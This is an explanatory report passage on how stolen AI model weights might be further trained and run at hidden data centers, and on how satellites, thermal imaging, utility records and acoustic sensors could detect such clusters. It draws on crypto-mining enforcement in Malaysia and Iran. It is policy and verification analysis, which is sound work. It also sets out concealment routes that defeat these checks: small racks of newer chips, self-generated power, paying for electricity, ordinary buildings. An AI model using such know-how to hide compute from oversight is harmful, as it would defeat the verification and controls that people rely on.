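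Training a model in a specialty takes more compute, and how much more depends on what the model already knows. The closest lawful parallel to a thief's project is Composer 2, a coding model that the company behind the programming tool Cursor built on the open weights of Kimi K2.5, a predecessor of K2.6. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company first continued the model's pre-training on a large collection of data, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks. In tests on a smaller model, more continued pre-training led to better results from reinforcement learning. So a company can do extensive further training on a trillion-parameter model that it did not develop, and a capable thief could presumably do the same.

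Researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning can raise a model's general capability. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that it mostly selects among things a model can already do. If so, a thief could bring out latent abilities in the stolen weights but would struggle to go beyond them. Results from the leading developers suggest that the gains can still be large. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), the Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 149, while GPT-4.5 scored 137 despite doing better in pre-training. The test setups differed, so small gaps between scores mean little. On a separate index, Epoch AI finds that the best models have improved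 by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

These gains are already in the weights of a finished model when someone steals it. To improve on them, the thief would have to start where the developer stopped, and returns from reinforcement learning diminish. Khatri and colleagues describe them with the curve

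gain = maximum gain / (1 + (M / C)^B)

where C is the compute spent so far, M is the amount that achieves half of the maximum gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, spending M achieves half of the possible gain, twice as much achieves two thirds, and four times as much achieves 80%. A thief who carries on with the developer's own recipe would be on the flat part of this curve. New kinds of tasks leave more room for improvement, and so do better methods. In one of Khatri and colleagues' experiments, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the highest achievable score from 0.52 to 0.61. Skilled researchers may therefore be worth more to a thief than additional chips.

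Nobody outside the leading companies knows how much compute it would take to match their reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that the best share of total compute to spend on it rises from about 20% to 28% as models grow from 50 million to 680 million parameters. These shares may not apply to frontier models, which are more than a thousand times larger, and *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds that the best share eventually falls as budgets increase. If a developer spent 20% of a 10^26 FLOP training budget on reinforcement learning, that would be 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A thousand H100s would need about a year and seven months to perform that much computation, and 10,000 would need about two months.

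A thief might also steal a model that has only been through pre-training. Most of the gains from reinforcement learning would then still be available, and R1 is the better guide to how much compute they would take. R1's reinforcement learning turned such a model into one of the leading reasoning models of early 2025 in less than two weeks on 512 chips.

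## What can satellites and aircraft see, and down to what size?

A large data center needs a lot of cooling equipment, most of which stands on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it. Independent researchers use such images to find and measure sites with tens of thousands of chips. Someone running stolen weights may need only a rack or two, and a cluster that small can use the same cooling equipment as a shop or an office.

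### From fans to chips

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates the power and computing capacity of large AI sites in a public database called the Frontier Data Centers Hub. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts make these estimates.

The analysts usually start with a company announcement, news story, social media post or commercial database that mentions a town or county, then look through images of the area. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they scanned the county and noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They also find some sites by accident. While looking for part of a Meta data center in Ohio, they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites.

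To confirm that a building is a data center, analysts look for a combination of cooling equipment, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. Warehouses and factories rarely have all three.

They then identify the type of cooling equipment and count the units and their fans, which requires images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less. Cooling towers get rid of heat by evaporating water, and their fans can be several meters across. Air-cooled chillers are refrigeration machines that blow heat into the air through many smaller fans. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, each chiller has 24 fans.

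Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to build a statistical model that estimates cooling capacity from the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of each unit. One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts, and the water flow listed in a permit for the building implies about 212 megawatts.

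Two more formulas lead from cooling to chips:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

IT power is the power that the computing equipment draws. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lights and power supplies. The server overhead covers the parts of each server other than its AI chips, and the IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers the remaining computing equipment. An H100 and its share of the server draw 1,275 watts, so once the IT overhead is included, a building with 100 megawatts of IT power could hold about 69,000 H100s.

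Satellite images don't show which chips a data center contains. Epoch AI infers the type from what the owner was buying at the time, and assumes that chips go into service about three months after their sale. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the whole Omaha site has 237 megawatts of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents, based on four types of Google's own chips. Inferring the chip type would be much harder at a covert site, where the owner may be unknown. Newer chips do far more work per kilowatt than older ones, so the same cooling equipment could support a modest amount of computing or a very large amount.

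### How accurate and complete the estimates are

An estimate based only on product specifications could be off by up to a factor of two in either direction, because the same cooling unit can run at different settings. But Epoch AI's estimates were almost exact in the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity. Where it had another figure for comparison, such as a known number of chips, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but it adjusted its model to fit some of these comparison figures, so errors at new sites could be larger.

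Misidentifying cooling equipment can cause much bigger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and the model's estimate came out at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Some data centers lack the most useful clue, which is outdoor fans that the model can count. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips, far more than a thief would need. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

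In December 2026, Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers Hub covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The 96 data centers it covers have a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts. An older figure of 15% comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). When that piece announced the project on November 4, 2025, the hub covered only 13 sites, all in the United States, with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had delivered. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes the 15% with its date, but Koopmanschap and Barten still use it in their 2026 assessment of detection methods.

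Neither percentage measures how well satellites can find a hidden site. Epoch AI prioritizes the largest data centers and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so the missing half includes many sites its analysts have not tried to measure. Most owners of large data centers also announce them, apply for permits and attract news coverage, which makes the hub easier to compile. Epoch AI warns that it may miss obscure sites, and that the many data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant share of AI computing. A covert cluster of 1,000 GB300s would draw about 2 megawatts.

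### Where images corrected the official account

Images are most useful for checking claims about a known site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives two examples.

The first is a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its developer, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that construction had begun, and a free satellite image with 10-meter pixels, taken the day before the announcement, supports this. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the visible steel frame was only nearing completion in late August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but its schedule also slipped. It had first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, and by April it was giving December 2026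 as the date for the initial phase.

The second is Colossus, the data center that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines. In spring 2025, photographs from a specially commissioned airplane flight showed 35, although the Federation of American Scientists notes that satellite images could also have revealed them. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12.

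The images of Colossus gave a much rougher idea of its size. Epoch AI used its cooling model to estimate the site's power at 200 to 500 megawatts, a range that includes the published figure of 300. The range was this wide even though the site's location, owner and purpose were all public.

In both cases the analysts knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite photography a poor way to find data centers whose locations aren't already known, because even a very large one may look like any other big building. An image of the Ajman site from May 2024, five months before the announcement, shows two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units, but nothing to indicate that a data center was coming.

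Cost is another obstacle to a broad search. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Even at $15, imaging an area the size of France once would cost about $8 million, and someone would still have to examine every building. Governments with their own satellites avoid the purchase price but still have to analyze the images. Clouds can delay imaging by weeks in rainy regions.

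Satellite and aerial images reveal the most about a data center during construction. Analysts can watch for cleared land, foundations and a steel frame, and before the roof goes on they may be able to estimate how many rows of racks the hall will hold. Once finished, a data center changes little from the outside. Small clusters can fit in existing buildings, so they may never require visible construction.

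### How the visible signs fade with size

Koopmanschap and Barten compare the cooling equipment of facilities with 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100s. A site with 10,000 chips has to get rid of about 10 megawatts of heat. It typically uses rows of cooling towers or a large plant of water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. For 1,000 chips, or 1 megawatt, manufacturers' standard designs use air-cooled chillers, long boxes that sit on the roof or on a concrete pad. With 100 chips, or 100 kilowatts, the whole facility fits in a 12-meter container, and its outdoor units look like ordinary air-conditioning units.

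The table shows how common this equipment is on commercial buildings in the United States, based on a 2018 government survey. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Cooling towers in commercial buildings* (2024) covers towers, and the agency's *Table B4. Census region and division, number of buildings, 2018* (2021) counts buildings with the other two types. Koopmanschap and Barten give the shares of floor space for those two.

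| Cluster | Typical cooling equipment | Share of buildings with this type | Share of floor space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s, 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plant | 3% (towers) | 17% (towers) |
| 1,000 H100s, 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 3% (all central chillers) | 19% (all central chillers) |
| 100 H100s, 100 kW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% | 58% |

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a 10-megawatt site stands out because its cooling system is unusually large for its building. Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, but large cooling systems normally serve much larger buildings. About 43% of buildings above 18,500 square meters (200,000 square feet) have a cooling tower, compared with about 3% of smaller ones. A row of tall towers beside a small building is therefore suspicious, even though cooling towers in general are about as common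 as chillers.

A cooling tower on a building below that size is still only a lead, because an analyst can easily see the tower but not what it is for. The United States has nearly 5.9 million commercial buildings below that size, and 3% of them, about 175,000, have cooling towers. Most of those towers are probably much smaller than the ones a 10-megawatt site needs, so an analyst would have to measure them as well as spot them. The clue is also weaker if the chips are in a large building, where towers are common. The Energy Information Administration withheld the answers about cooling towers from its published survey data because people could have used such a visible feature to identify individual buildings.

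A 1-megawatt cluster's cooling equipment would not look out of place on a medium-sized building, since about 202,000 American commercial buildings, including hospitals, hotels and offices, have central chillers. The kind of cooling equipment a 100-kilowatt cluster needs is on more than 2.5 million buildings. Even knowing which buildings contain data centers would not narrow the search much, because 116,000 commercial buildings in the survey had one, mostly for ordinary business computing.

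These sizes matter because even a small cluster can do a lot with a stolen model. A single GB300 rack, which can run about 2,150 conversations with K2.6 at once, draws around 150 kilowatts, close to the bottom row of the table. Large operations can also shrink by switching to newer chips. A service that would need 10 megawatts of H200s to run K2.6 needs only about 1 megawatt of GB300s, so an operator who replaced its chips could do the same work with cooling equipment that wouldn't draw a satellite analyst's attention.

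For similar reasons, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* treats an ordinary industrial building as an easier place to hide a data center than the seabed or a mine.

### One small test of an automated search

Nobody can inspect millions of buildings by eye, so a national search would need software to pick out candidates. The Federation of American Scientists describes automated detection of data centers as mostly conceptual. But in 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a simple classifier, a program that sorts buildings into data centers and everything else.

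Koopmanschap and Barten report that the detection method they tested recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in the test sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the smallest belonged to a university. This result is the main evidence for the often-repeated claim that satellites can find clusters down to about 10,000 H100s.

Four misses are weak evidence about small sites. A classifier that normally recognized a quarter of them would still miss four in a row about a third of the time, and one that recognized half would do so about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so this classifier could start to fail anywhere in that range.

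The perfect score on large sites also needs caution, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many there were. If there were 20, for example, the classifier could plausibly still miss one large site in ten. They also report no false-alarm rate, the share of innocent buildings that a test flags. The classifier's usefulness for a search depends on that rate. If it wrongly flagged 1% of American commercial buildings, inspectors would have about 59,000 false leads.

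Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip figure rests on this single analysis. They think it shows that detection is possible at that size, but it does not establish the smallest size anyone could detect. More careful work might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may already be able to. Because the test result is consistent with the evidence from cooling equipment, a limit of several megawatts is plausible for ordinary satellite photographs. But Clymer's program did not have to deal with deliberate concealment, so it might also miss a hidden site above 10 megawatts.

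### What thermal images add

Ordinary satellite photographs record reflected sunlight. Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off, so they work at night and can show whether equipment is running.

SatVu, a London company, sells thermal images that each cover 16 square kilometers with 3.5-meter pixels, which is very sharp for a thermal satellite. The camera on its first satellite failed, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*, and the replacement, HotSat-2, went into orbit on March 30, 2026. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) describes how analysts can use such images to see which cooling units and substations are under load, and so tell whether a new data center has started up and how much of it is in use. Ordinary photographs show little of this once construction has finished.

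SatVu, which is selling to investors, says these signs often appear days or weeks before a public announcement. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) offers some early support from another industry. It includes an image of a Cuban oil refinery that HotSat-2 took two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude.

Thermal images can show that a building is using energy, but their main weakness is that they can't show whether the computers inside are running an AI model, let alone a stolen one. SatVu's best-known image of a data center, published in December 2025, shows the glowing cooling systems and substations of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas (SatVu, 2025). Bitcoin-mining computers draw a lot of power and run day and night, as AI chips do, and the heat they give off is no different.

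Tracking a building's temperature over the day might help a little. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centers may stay within a narrow temperature range because their chips and cooling run constantly. Most offices warm up and cool down with their working hours. But a steady temperature would also fit a bitcoin mine, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can tell AI data centers from others.

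Checking for a steady temperature requires images of the same place at different hours. HotSat-2 crosses the equator at noon local time, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Satellite* record, so it passes over most places around noon and midnight. The midnight images are probably more useful, since the sun heats every roof by day. SatVu plans more satellites, but clouds will block their view too.

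Small clusters are also hard to detect with thermal cameras. A shipping container is about 2.4 meters wide, narrower than one of HotSat-2's pixels, so the heat from a 100-kilowatt cluster inside it would blend with the heat of its surroundings. If an analyst did notice a warm spot, the most likely explanation would be a commercial refrigerator or an air conditioner.

### What aircraft add

Airplanes and drones fly much closer than satellites. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, they can take pictures with a resolution of centimeters and photograph a building from the side. This could help with sites such as Amazon's standard data centers, whose cooling systems are hard to analyze from directly above. Epoch AI already uses video and thermal images from drones to identify equipment and work out when a data center starts operating.

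Closer pictures still show only the outside of a building. They could help an analyst tell a cooling tower from a condenser or count the fans on a chiller, which would make measurements of a site of several megawatts more accurate. They would help much less at 100 kilowatts, where the equipment is the same as an office's. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect aerial searches to become less effective as clusters get smaller, much as satellite searches do.

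Aircraft also need permission to enter a country's airspace, while satellites can photograph any country without it. A government can keep foreign planes and drones out, and states are the operators best able to run a large hidden site. The flight over Colossus, in Memphis, was possible because the United States allows such flights. Aerial searches are therefore better suited to police looking for a company or criminal group on their own territory, or to inspectors with a treaty right to fly. Both would first need a short list of suspicious buildings, because a plane can examine only a small area on each flight.

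## What do electricity use, heat and noise reveal?

A cluster too small to stand out in a satellite image still needs electricity, which a power company meters unless the operator generates its own. The fans and compressors that remove the chips' heat also make noise. Utilities and police already use these signs to find illegal cryptocurrency mines, many of which draw about as much power as a small AI cluster.

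### What the power company sees

Most businesses use much more electricity by day than at night. A cluster that works around the clock does not, and Koopmanschap and Barten describe the pattern a utility would look for as a high, continuous and flat load. A common measure of flatness is the load factor:

load factor = average power / peak power

An office that draws 100 kilowatts for ten hours a day and 30 for the other fourteen averages 59 kilowatts, so its load factor is 0.59. A cluster that draws a steady 100 kilowatts has a load factor of 1. Over a year, the cluster uses about 70% more electricity than the office, although both have the same peak.

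A site's electricity meter measures the power used for cooling and power conversion as well as by the servers. Pilz and Heim (2023) estimate in *Compute at Scale* that this overhead makes up 10% to 40% of a data center's total consumption, with small sites usually toward the upper end. A site whose servers draw 1 megawatt could therefore draw 1.1 to 1.7 megawatts in total.

Many innocent customers have the same flat pattern. Cold stores and supermarkets run their refrigeration all night, and telephone exchanges and hospitals operate around the clock. Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories run continuously because stopping and restarting them is expensive. Cryptocurrency mines and ordinary data centers also run day and night. A search for flat loads would rule out most offices and schools but leave many other innocent customers to check.

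Data centers alone would make up thousands of entries. In 2023, Pilz and Heim estimated that the world had about 140 data centers above 100 megawatts (range 110 to 225) and about 400 between 10 and 100 megawatts (range 225 to 1,100). Koopmanschap and Barten add these ranges together to get 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts. Pilz and Heim also estimated that there were 10,000 to 30,000 sites above 0.1 megawatts, which is roughly the size of a 100-chip cluster.

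These counts were probably too low even in 2023. Pilz and Heim expected to miss a significant number of sites because there is little public data on China and companies that run their own data centers often do not report them systematically, whereas those that rent out space generally do so fairly systematically. Developers have also built many data centers since then, including most of those that Epoch AI now tracks.

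A utility can easily find a steady 10-megawatt load in its records because few customers use that much power. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the load alone does not show that a site is running AI. Cryptocurrency mines, many factories, and large hospital and university campuses also have heavy continuous loads. In the United States, the Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, or 75 megawatts each on average.

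A cluster that draws 1 megawatt uses about as much power as some hotels, cold-storage warehouses and mid-size hospitals. Millions of American businesses use about as much as a 100-kilowatt cluster, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. That is probably an overstatement, because the United States has only about 6 million commercial buildings and most are small. But even if only 2% of those 6 million buildings drew 100 kilowatts through the night, investigators would have more than 100,000 candidates.

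*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more pessimistic about mid-size clusters. It estimates that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes use, and considers this too little for power use to be a good way of finding secret data centers. Newer chips make detection harder. An operator who replaces H200s with GB300s can do the same work with a tenth of the power, and the number of other electricity users with similar demand then goes from fairly small to very large.

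### Loads that do not fit the building

A utility also knows what kind of customer it serves, which can matter more than how the customer's power use varies over time. The figures for 5,000 H100s imply that an average American home draws about 1.1 kilowatts. One B300 server, which can hold a stolen model the size of K2.6, draws about 15 kilowatts. That server would raise an ordinary home's electricity bill more than tenfold, and a utility that compared homes with their neighbors could spot it easily. It would go unnoticed in a supermarket because the freezers' power use would hide it.

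Whether electricity records help reveal a cluster therefore depends on its surroundings as well as its size. A cluster drawing several megawatts may be unremarkable in an industrial park, even though a few kilowatts may be suspicious in an empty shop. A sudden change in electricity use is another clue. If a shop that has used 5 kilowatts for years starts drawing 80 around the clock, its business has probably changed, although the owner may only have installed cold storage.

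Images can help with the same comparison. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a building that looks normal from above may still draw an abnormal amount of power, and vice versa. A building of only 2,000 square meters that draws 10 megawatts would be worth investigating even if its cooling equipment were hidden. But few searchers have both images and electricity records. A foreign intelligence agency may have only the images, while a utility has the records but no reason to buy images.

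### When an AI cluster's load is not flat

A cluster that runs inference for people may not have a flat electrical load. A chatbot must answer within seconds, so the operator cannot save the day's questions and process them at night. If most users live in one time zone, the chips are busy during the day and partly idle at night. Idle chips draw less power, so the cluster's load could rise and fall much like an office's, and a search for flat loads would miss it.

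Batch work, such as fine-tuning, sorting intercepted messages or running long agent tasks, has no user waiting for an immediate answer. It can run overnight, and each job can start as soon as the last one ends. A long reinforcement-learning run can keep electricity use fairly steady for weeks if the chips rarely have to wait for outside programs.

Most of the likely uses of a stolen model are closer to batch work. A surveillance agency can process text at any hour, and hacking or research agents can run around the clock. AI chips are also expensive, so any operator has a reason to fill quiet hours with other jobs. A flat load is therefore a reasonable first guess. However, Pilz and Heim note that companies typically use the same clusters for training and inference, and the balance between the two could change from week to week. Without measurements of how much inference loads vary over a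 day, it is not possible to estimate how many real clusters a flat-load filter would catch.

### Who can use the records

Electricity records are most useful to a government searching its own territory for a cluster run by a company or criminal group. The government can order the utility to hand over meter data, and the search costs little because the meters are already installed. A foreign government has no such power. If a state runs the hidden cluster, it may also own the utility, and inspectors would have to trust whatever records the state chose to show them.

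An operator can also avoid the utility by generating its own power. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this fairly straightforward at any scale, and they expect it to become less suspicious as governments encourage data centers to do the same. But it requires burning fuel or covering land with solar panels, and a large plant is easier to see than a utility connection. States could also use naval reactors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that these produce from tens of megawatts to the low hundreds, and that the United States has at least 100 of them. One reactor could power thousands of AI chips without adding load to the public grid.

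At a small site, a customer who runs one rack and pays for its electricity may have little reason to hide the load from the utility, because many ordinary buildings draw as much power.

### Listening from outside the building

Investigators who suspect a particular building can put instruments near it. Intelligence agencies call this geophysical MASINT (measurement and signature intelligence). Koopmanschap and Barten list three signals it could pick up from a cluster: ground vibrations from compressors and fans, airborne noise, and electromagnetic emissions from the computing equipment.

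Such sensors could show that machinery is running in a supposedly empty building, or running all night in one that is supposed to be closed. They are especially useful for underground sites, which cameras cannot capture. Koopmanschap and Barten note that seismic sensors can reveal activity below the surface, although vibration damping could defeat them.

Machinery is easier to detect than to identify. A compressor that cools AI chips vibrates much like one that cools frozen food, and almost all electronics emit some electromagnetic radiation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that techniques for detecting underground construction are already in use but may not, on their own, distinguish data centers from other underground structures.

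Range is the main reason these sensors cannot search a country. In open air, sound from a small source gets weaker with distance according to this rule:

drop in decibels = 20 × log10(far distance / near distance)

Noise falls by 20 decibels with every tenfold increase in distance. A cooling unit that measures 70 decibels at 3 meters, about as loud as a vacuum cleaner, would measure 50 decibels at 30 meters and 30 decibels at 300 meters, which is quieter than the background noise of most towns. Walls and other buildings would reduce the noise further.

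A sensor that could reliably detect such a unit from 300 meters away would cover about 0.28 square kilometers. Covering a country the size of France would take nearly 2 million sensors, which would also pick up every supermarket and air-conditioned hotel. Better instruments have a longer range, but they also pick up more unrelated machinery. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore describe MASINT as a tool for confirming a suspicion. Investigators first need other evidence to lead them to the right street.

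### A field test in Malaysia

Illegal cryptocurrency mining shows how well these methods work in practice. Miners compete to solve mathematical puzzles with specialized computers, and the winners earn new coins. From the outside, a mine looks much like an AI cluster that draws the same power.

Malaysia has published some of the most detailed figures on electricity theft for crypto mining. Its national utility, Tenaga Nasional, identified 13,827 premises that stole electricity for mining between 2020 and August 2025, according to The Block's *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* (2025). The thefts cost at least 4.57 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion), or about $80,000 per site. DW's *Southeast Asia grows wary of crypto mining* (2025) calls the premises suspected rather than proven mines. It also quotes Saaidal Razalli Azzuhri, a telecommunications expert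 at the University of Malaya, who considers the loss a lower bound because it covers only sites that investigators found and inspected.

Police raided these sites 3,049 times between 2022 and May 2026 and made 629 arrests, according to *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026). They seized 75,578 machines, an average of about 25 per raid.

The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025) describes how investigators searched for the miners. They used drones to look for unexpected heat above shops and abandoned houses, and police on the ground used handheld sensors to detect irregular power use. Some leads came from neighbors who complained about strange bird noises. Officers found that miners were playing nature sounds to cover the noise of their machines.

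The utility is now also monitoring smart meters and has built a database of owners and tenants suspected of stealing electricity for mining. The Star reports that miners move from one empty shop or house to the next, so knowing who rented the last site may help investigators find the new one.

Even so, the mining has continued. Bernama's *Bitcoin Mining Power Theft Costs Nation RM700 Mln A Year* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a deputy minister put the losses at 700 million ringgit a year. The earlier total works out to about 800 million a year, so the annual loss had fallen only slightly, if at all, after thousands of raids. In November 2026 police seized another 48 machines in the town of Seri Iskandar, according to Astro Awani's *48 mesin bitcoin dirampas di Seri Iskandar*.

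Discovery can also take a long time. Malaysiakini's *How crypto miners are stealing power in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes 71 machines that ran around the clock in four rented premises in Johor state for about a month before police raided the sites in July 2026. Another group of miners moved into a half-empty shopping mall on the Strait of Malacca in early 2022. They left by early 2025, but only after a TikTok video of the operation went viral.

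### Iran, and China after its ban

Iran's low electricity prices attract cryptocurrency miners, and its power shortages give the authorities a strong reason to look for them. In March 2025, the state electricity company, Tavanir, reported that the authorities had seized more than 240,000 machines in three years, according to Iran International's *Iran says 240,000 cryptocurrency mining rigs seized in crackdown* (2025). The machines had drawn about 800 megawatts, close to the output of Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant.

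Iranian investigators find hidden cryptocurrency miners by looking for high electricity use and for surveillance cameras at places that would not normally need them, like empty shops and abandoned homes. They have trouble in large industrial areas, where heavy loads are normal, and an official told Iran International that tips from the public had been crucial there. Miners have also set up in mosques and schools, which get free or subsidized power, according to Blockworks' *It's Over 9,000*. Others pose as factories to get the cheap electricity meant for industry. Both kinds of site also help disguise the mining.

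Iran is unusual in having estimates of how many illegal cryptocurrency miners its searches missed. bne IntelliNews' *Iran seizes 240,000 illegal crypto miners as power theft concerns mount* (2025) cites estimates that three times as many illegal machines were still running as the authorities had seized, which would mean they had found about a quarter of the total. The head of Tehran Province's electricity distributor gave a lower figure of 427,000 active machines, according to WANA's *Iran ranks fourth in global cryptocurrency mining*, and said that 95% of them were illegal, according to CoinGeek's *Illegal crypto mining threatens Iran power grid*. His figures would mean the authorities had found 37% of the illegal machines.

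Neither percentage is a true detection rate, because the seizures took place over three years, miners can replace machines they lose, and any count of hidden machines is partly guesswork. But both suggest that a government with full access to its own grid and a strong motive to search it missed more machines than it found. In June 2026, police in Khuzestan province announced the seizure of 489 more (Monexus, 2026).

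China's experience is harder to interpret because many miners left the country. China was once the world's largest location for cryptocurrency mining, but the government banned it in 2021, citing financial stability and energy conservation. DW reports that several Southeast Asian countries then welcomed the departing miners, and that Laos offered them surplus hydropower. bne IntelliNews reports that Chinese mining farms also moved to Iran. A fall in mining within China would therefore not show that the authorities had found the hidden sites. National figures for mines discovered after the ban, comparable to those from Malaysia and Iran, are also hard to find, so China's case provides little evidence of how many miners stayed and avoided detection.

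### How small were the mines?

Many of the mines were about the size of a cluster that could run a stolen model. WANA reports that 104 farms found in Tehran Province had 1,465 machines drawing 3,359 kilowatts, or 2.3 kilowatts each. Tavanir's national figures work out to 3.3 kilowatts per machine. The table uses this range to estimate the power of the Malaysian sites. It also includes 1,620 farms that Iran closed in January 2021, which had a combined load of 250 megawatts, according to Blockworks. The last two columns use SemiAnalysis's measurements of K2.6.

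| Mines found | Machines per site | Power per site | AI hardware with similar power | Simultaneous conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tehran Province, 104 farms | 14 | 32 kW | 2 B300 servers | 120 |
| Johor, July 2026, 4 premises | 18 | 40–60 kW | 3–4 B300 servers | 180–240 |
| Malaysia, 3,049 raids | 25 | 60–80 kW | 4–5 B300 servers | 240–300 |
| Iran, January 2021, 1,620 farms | Not given | 150 kW | 1 GB300 rack | 2,150 |

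All of these averages are far below several megawatts, the size below which ordinary satellite photographs seem unable to reveal a site. They are also at or near the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect power monitoring to find nothing distinctive. So utilities and police can find very small computing sites, and have done so thousands of times.

### Why an AI cluster would be harder to find

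The mining record probably overstates how easily the same authorities could find an AI cluster, mainly because so many of the miners were stealing electricity. A utility can detect theft without knowing anything about the load's shape or purpose. It measures the power that leaves a local transformer and subtracts what the customers' meters record:

missing power = power supplied − sum of meter readings − normal losses

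Suppose a transformer serves 50 shops that average 5 kilowatts each, or 250 kilowatts together. If a cryptocurrency mine bypasses its meter and takes another 70 kilowatts, the gap between the power supplied and the power metered is more than a quarter of the recorded use, much larger than normal losses. The utility knows which transformer supplied the power, so it only has to search one neighborhood. If the miner paid for the same 70 kilowatts, the gap would disappear and the mine would look like an ordinary paying customer to the utility.

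Theft also gives the authorities a reason to act. Mining is legal in Malaysia for operators who meet requirements that, according to The Standard, include registration, environmental assessments and energy audits. The utility loses money to thieves but earns it from paying miners, so Malaysia's figures mostly measure how well the utility finds thieves. They are weak evidence of how many paying miners it could identify from their electricity use alone.

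An AI operator has much less reason to steal electricity than a bitcoin miner does. Azzuhri told DW that mining made sense only with extremely cheap or stolen power after the reward for mining bitcoin halved in April 2024. For AI, the chips cost far more than the electricity. A B300 server rents for about $17,500 a month, while running it at 15 kilowatts costs about $1,100 a month at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Stealing that power would save about 6% of the rental price and give the utility a reason to investigate.

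Investigators can also use electricity prices to decide where to look for cryptocurrency mines. Miners go where power is subsidized or easy to steal, which narrows the search to certain regions and types of building. But someone running a stolen model can pay the normal price almost anywhere, and may choose a building for its security or ordinary appearance.

Bitcoin mining leaves a public trace as well. All miners contribute to one worldwide network, and anyone can estimate its total computing power. Researchers at the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance have also estimated each country's share, and they put Malaysia's at 2.5% in January 2022. CoinGeek cites an estimate by the analytics firm Elliptic that Iran accounts for 4.5% of bitcoin mining. A government can use such figures to judge roughly how much mining to look for, although they don't separate legal from illegal mining or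 give an address, and Cambridge's latest survey had no new figure for Malaysia. A stolen model doesn't join a public network, so investigators may not know that there is anything to find.

Miners also give the authorities many chances to catch them. Malaysia recorded thousands of sites, and one arrest or suspicious lease could lead to several more. A state or criminal group might run a stolen model at a single site, with no earlier cases for investigators to learn from. Finding a quarter of all illegal machines is a real achievement against an industry, but the same odds would leave a three-in-four chance of missing a single hidden cluster.

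An AI operator could also finish its work before it is caught. The Johor mines ran for about a month before the raid, which is long enough to fine-tune a stolen model many times. If the operator is running agents rather than doing a single job, a raid after a month could still stop most of the harm.

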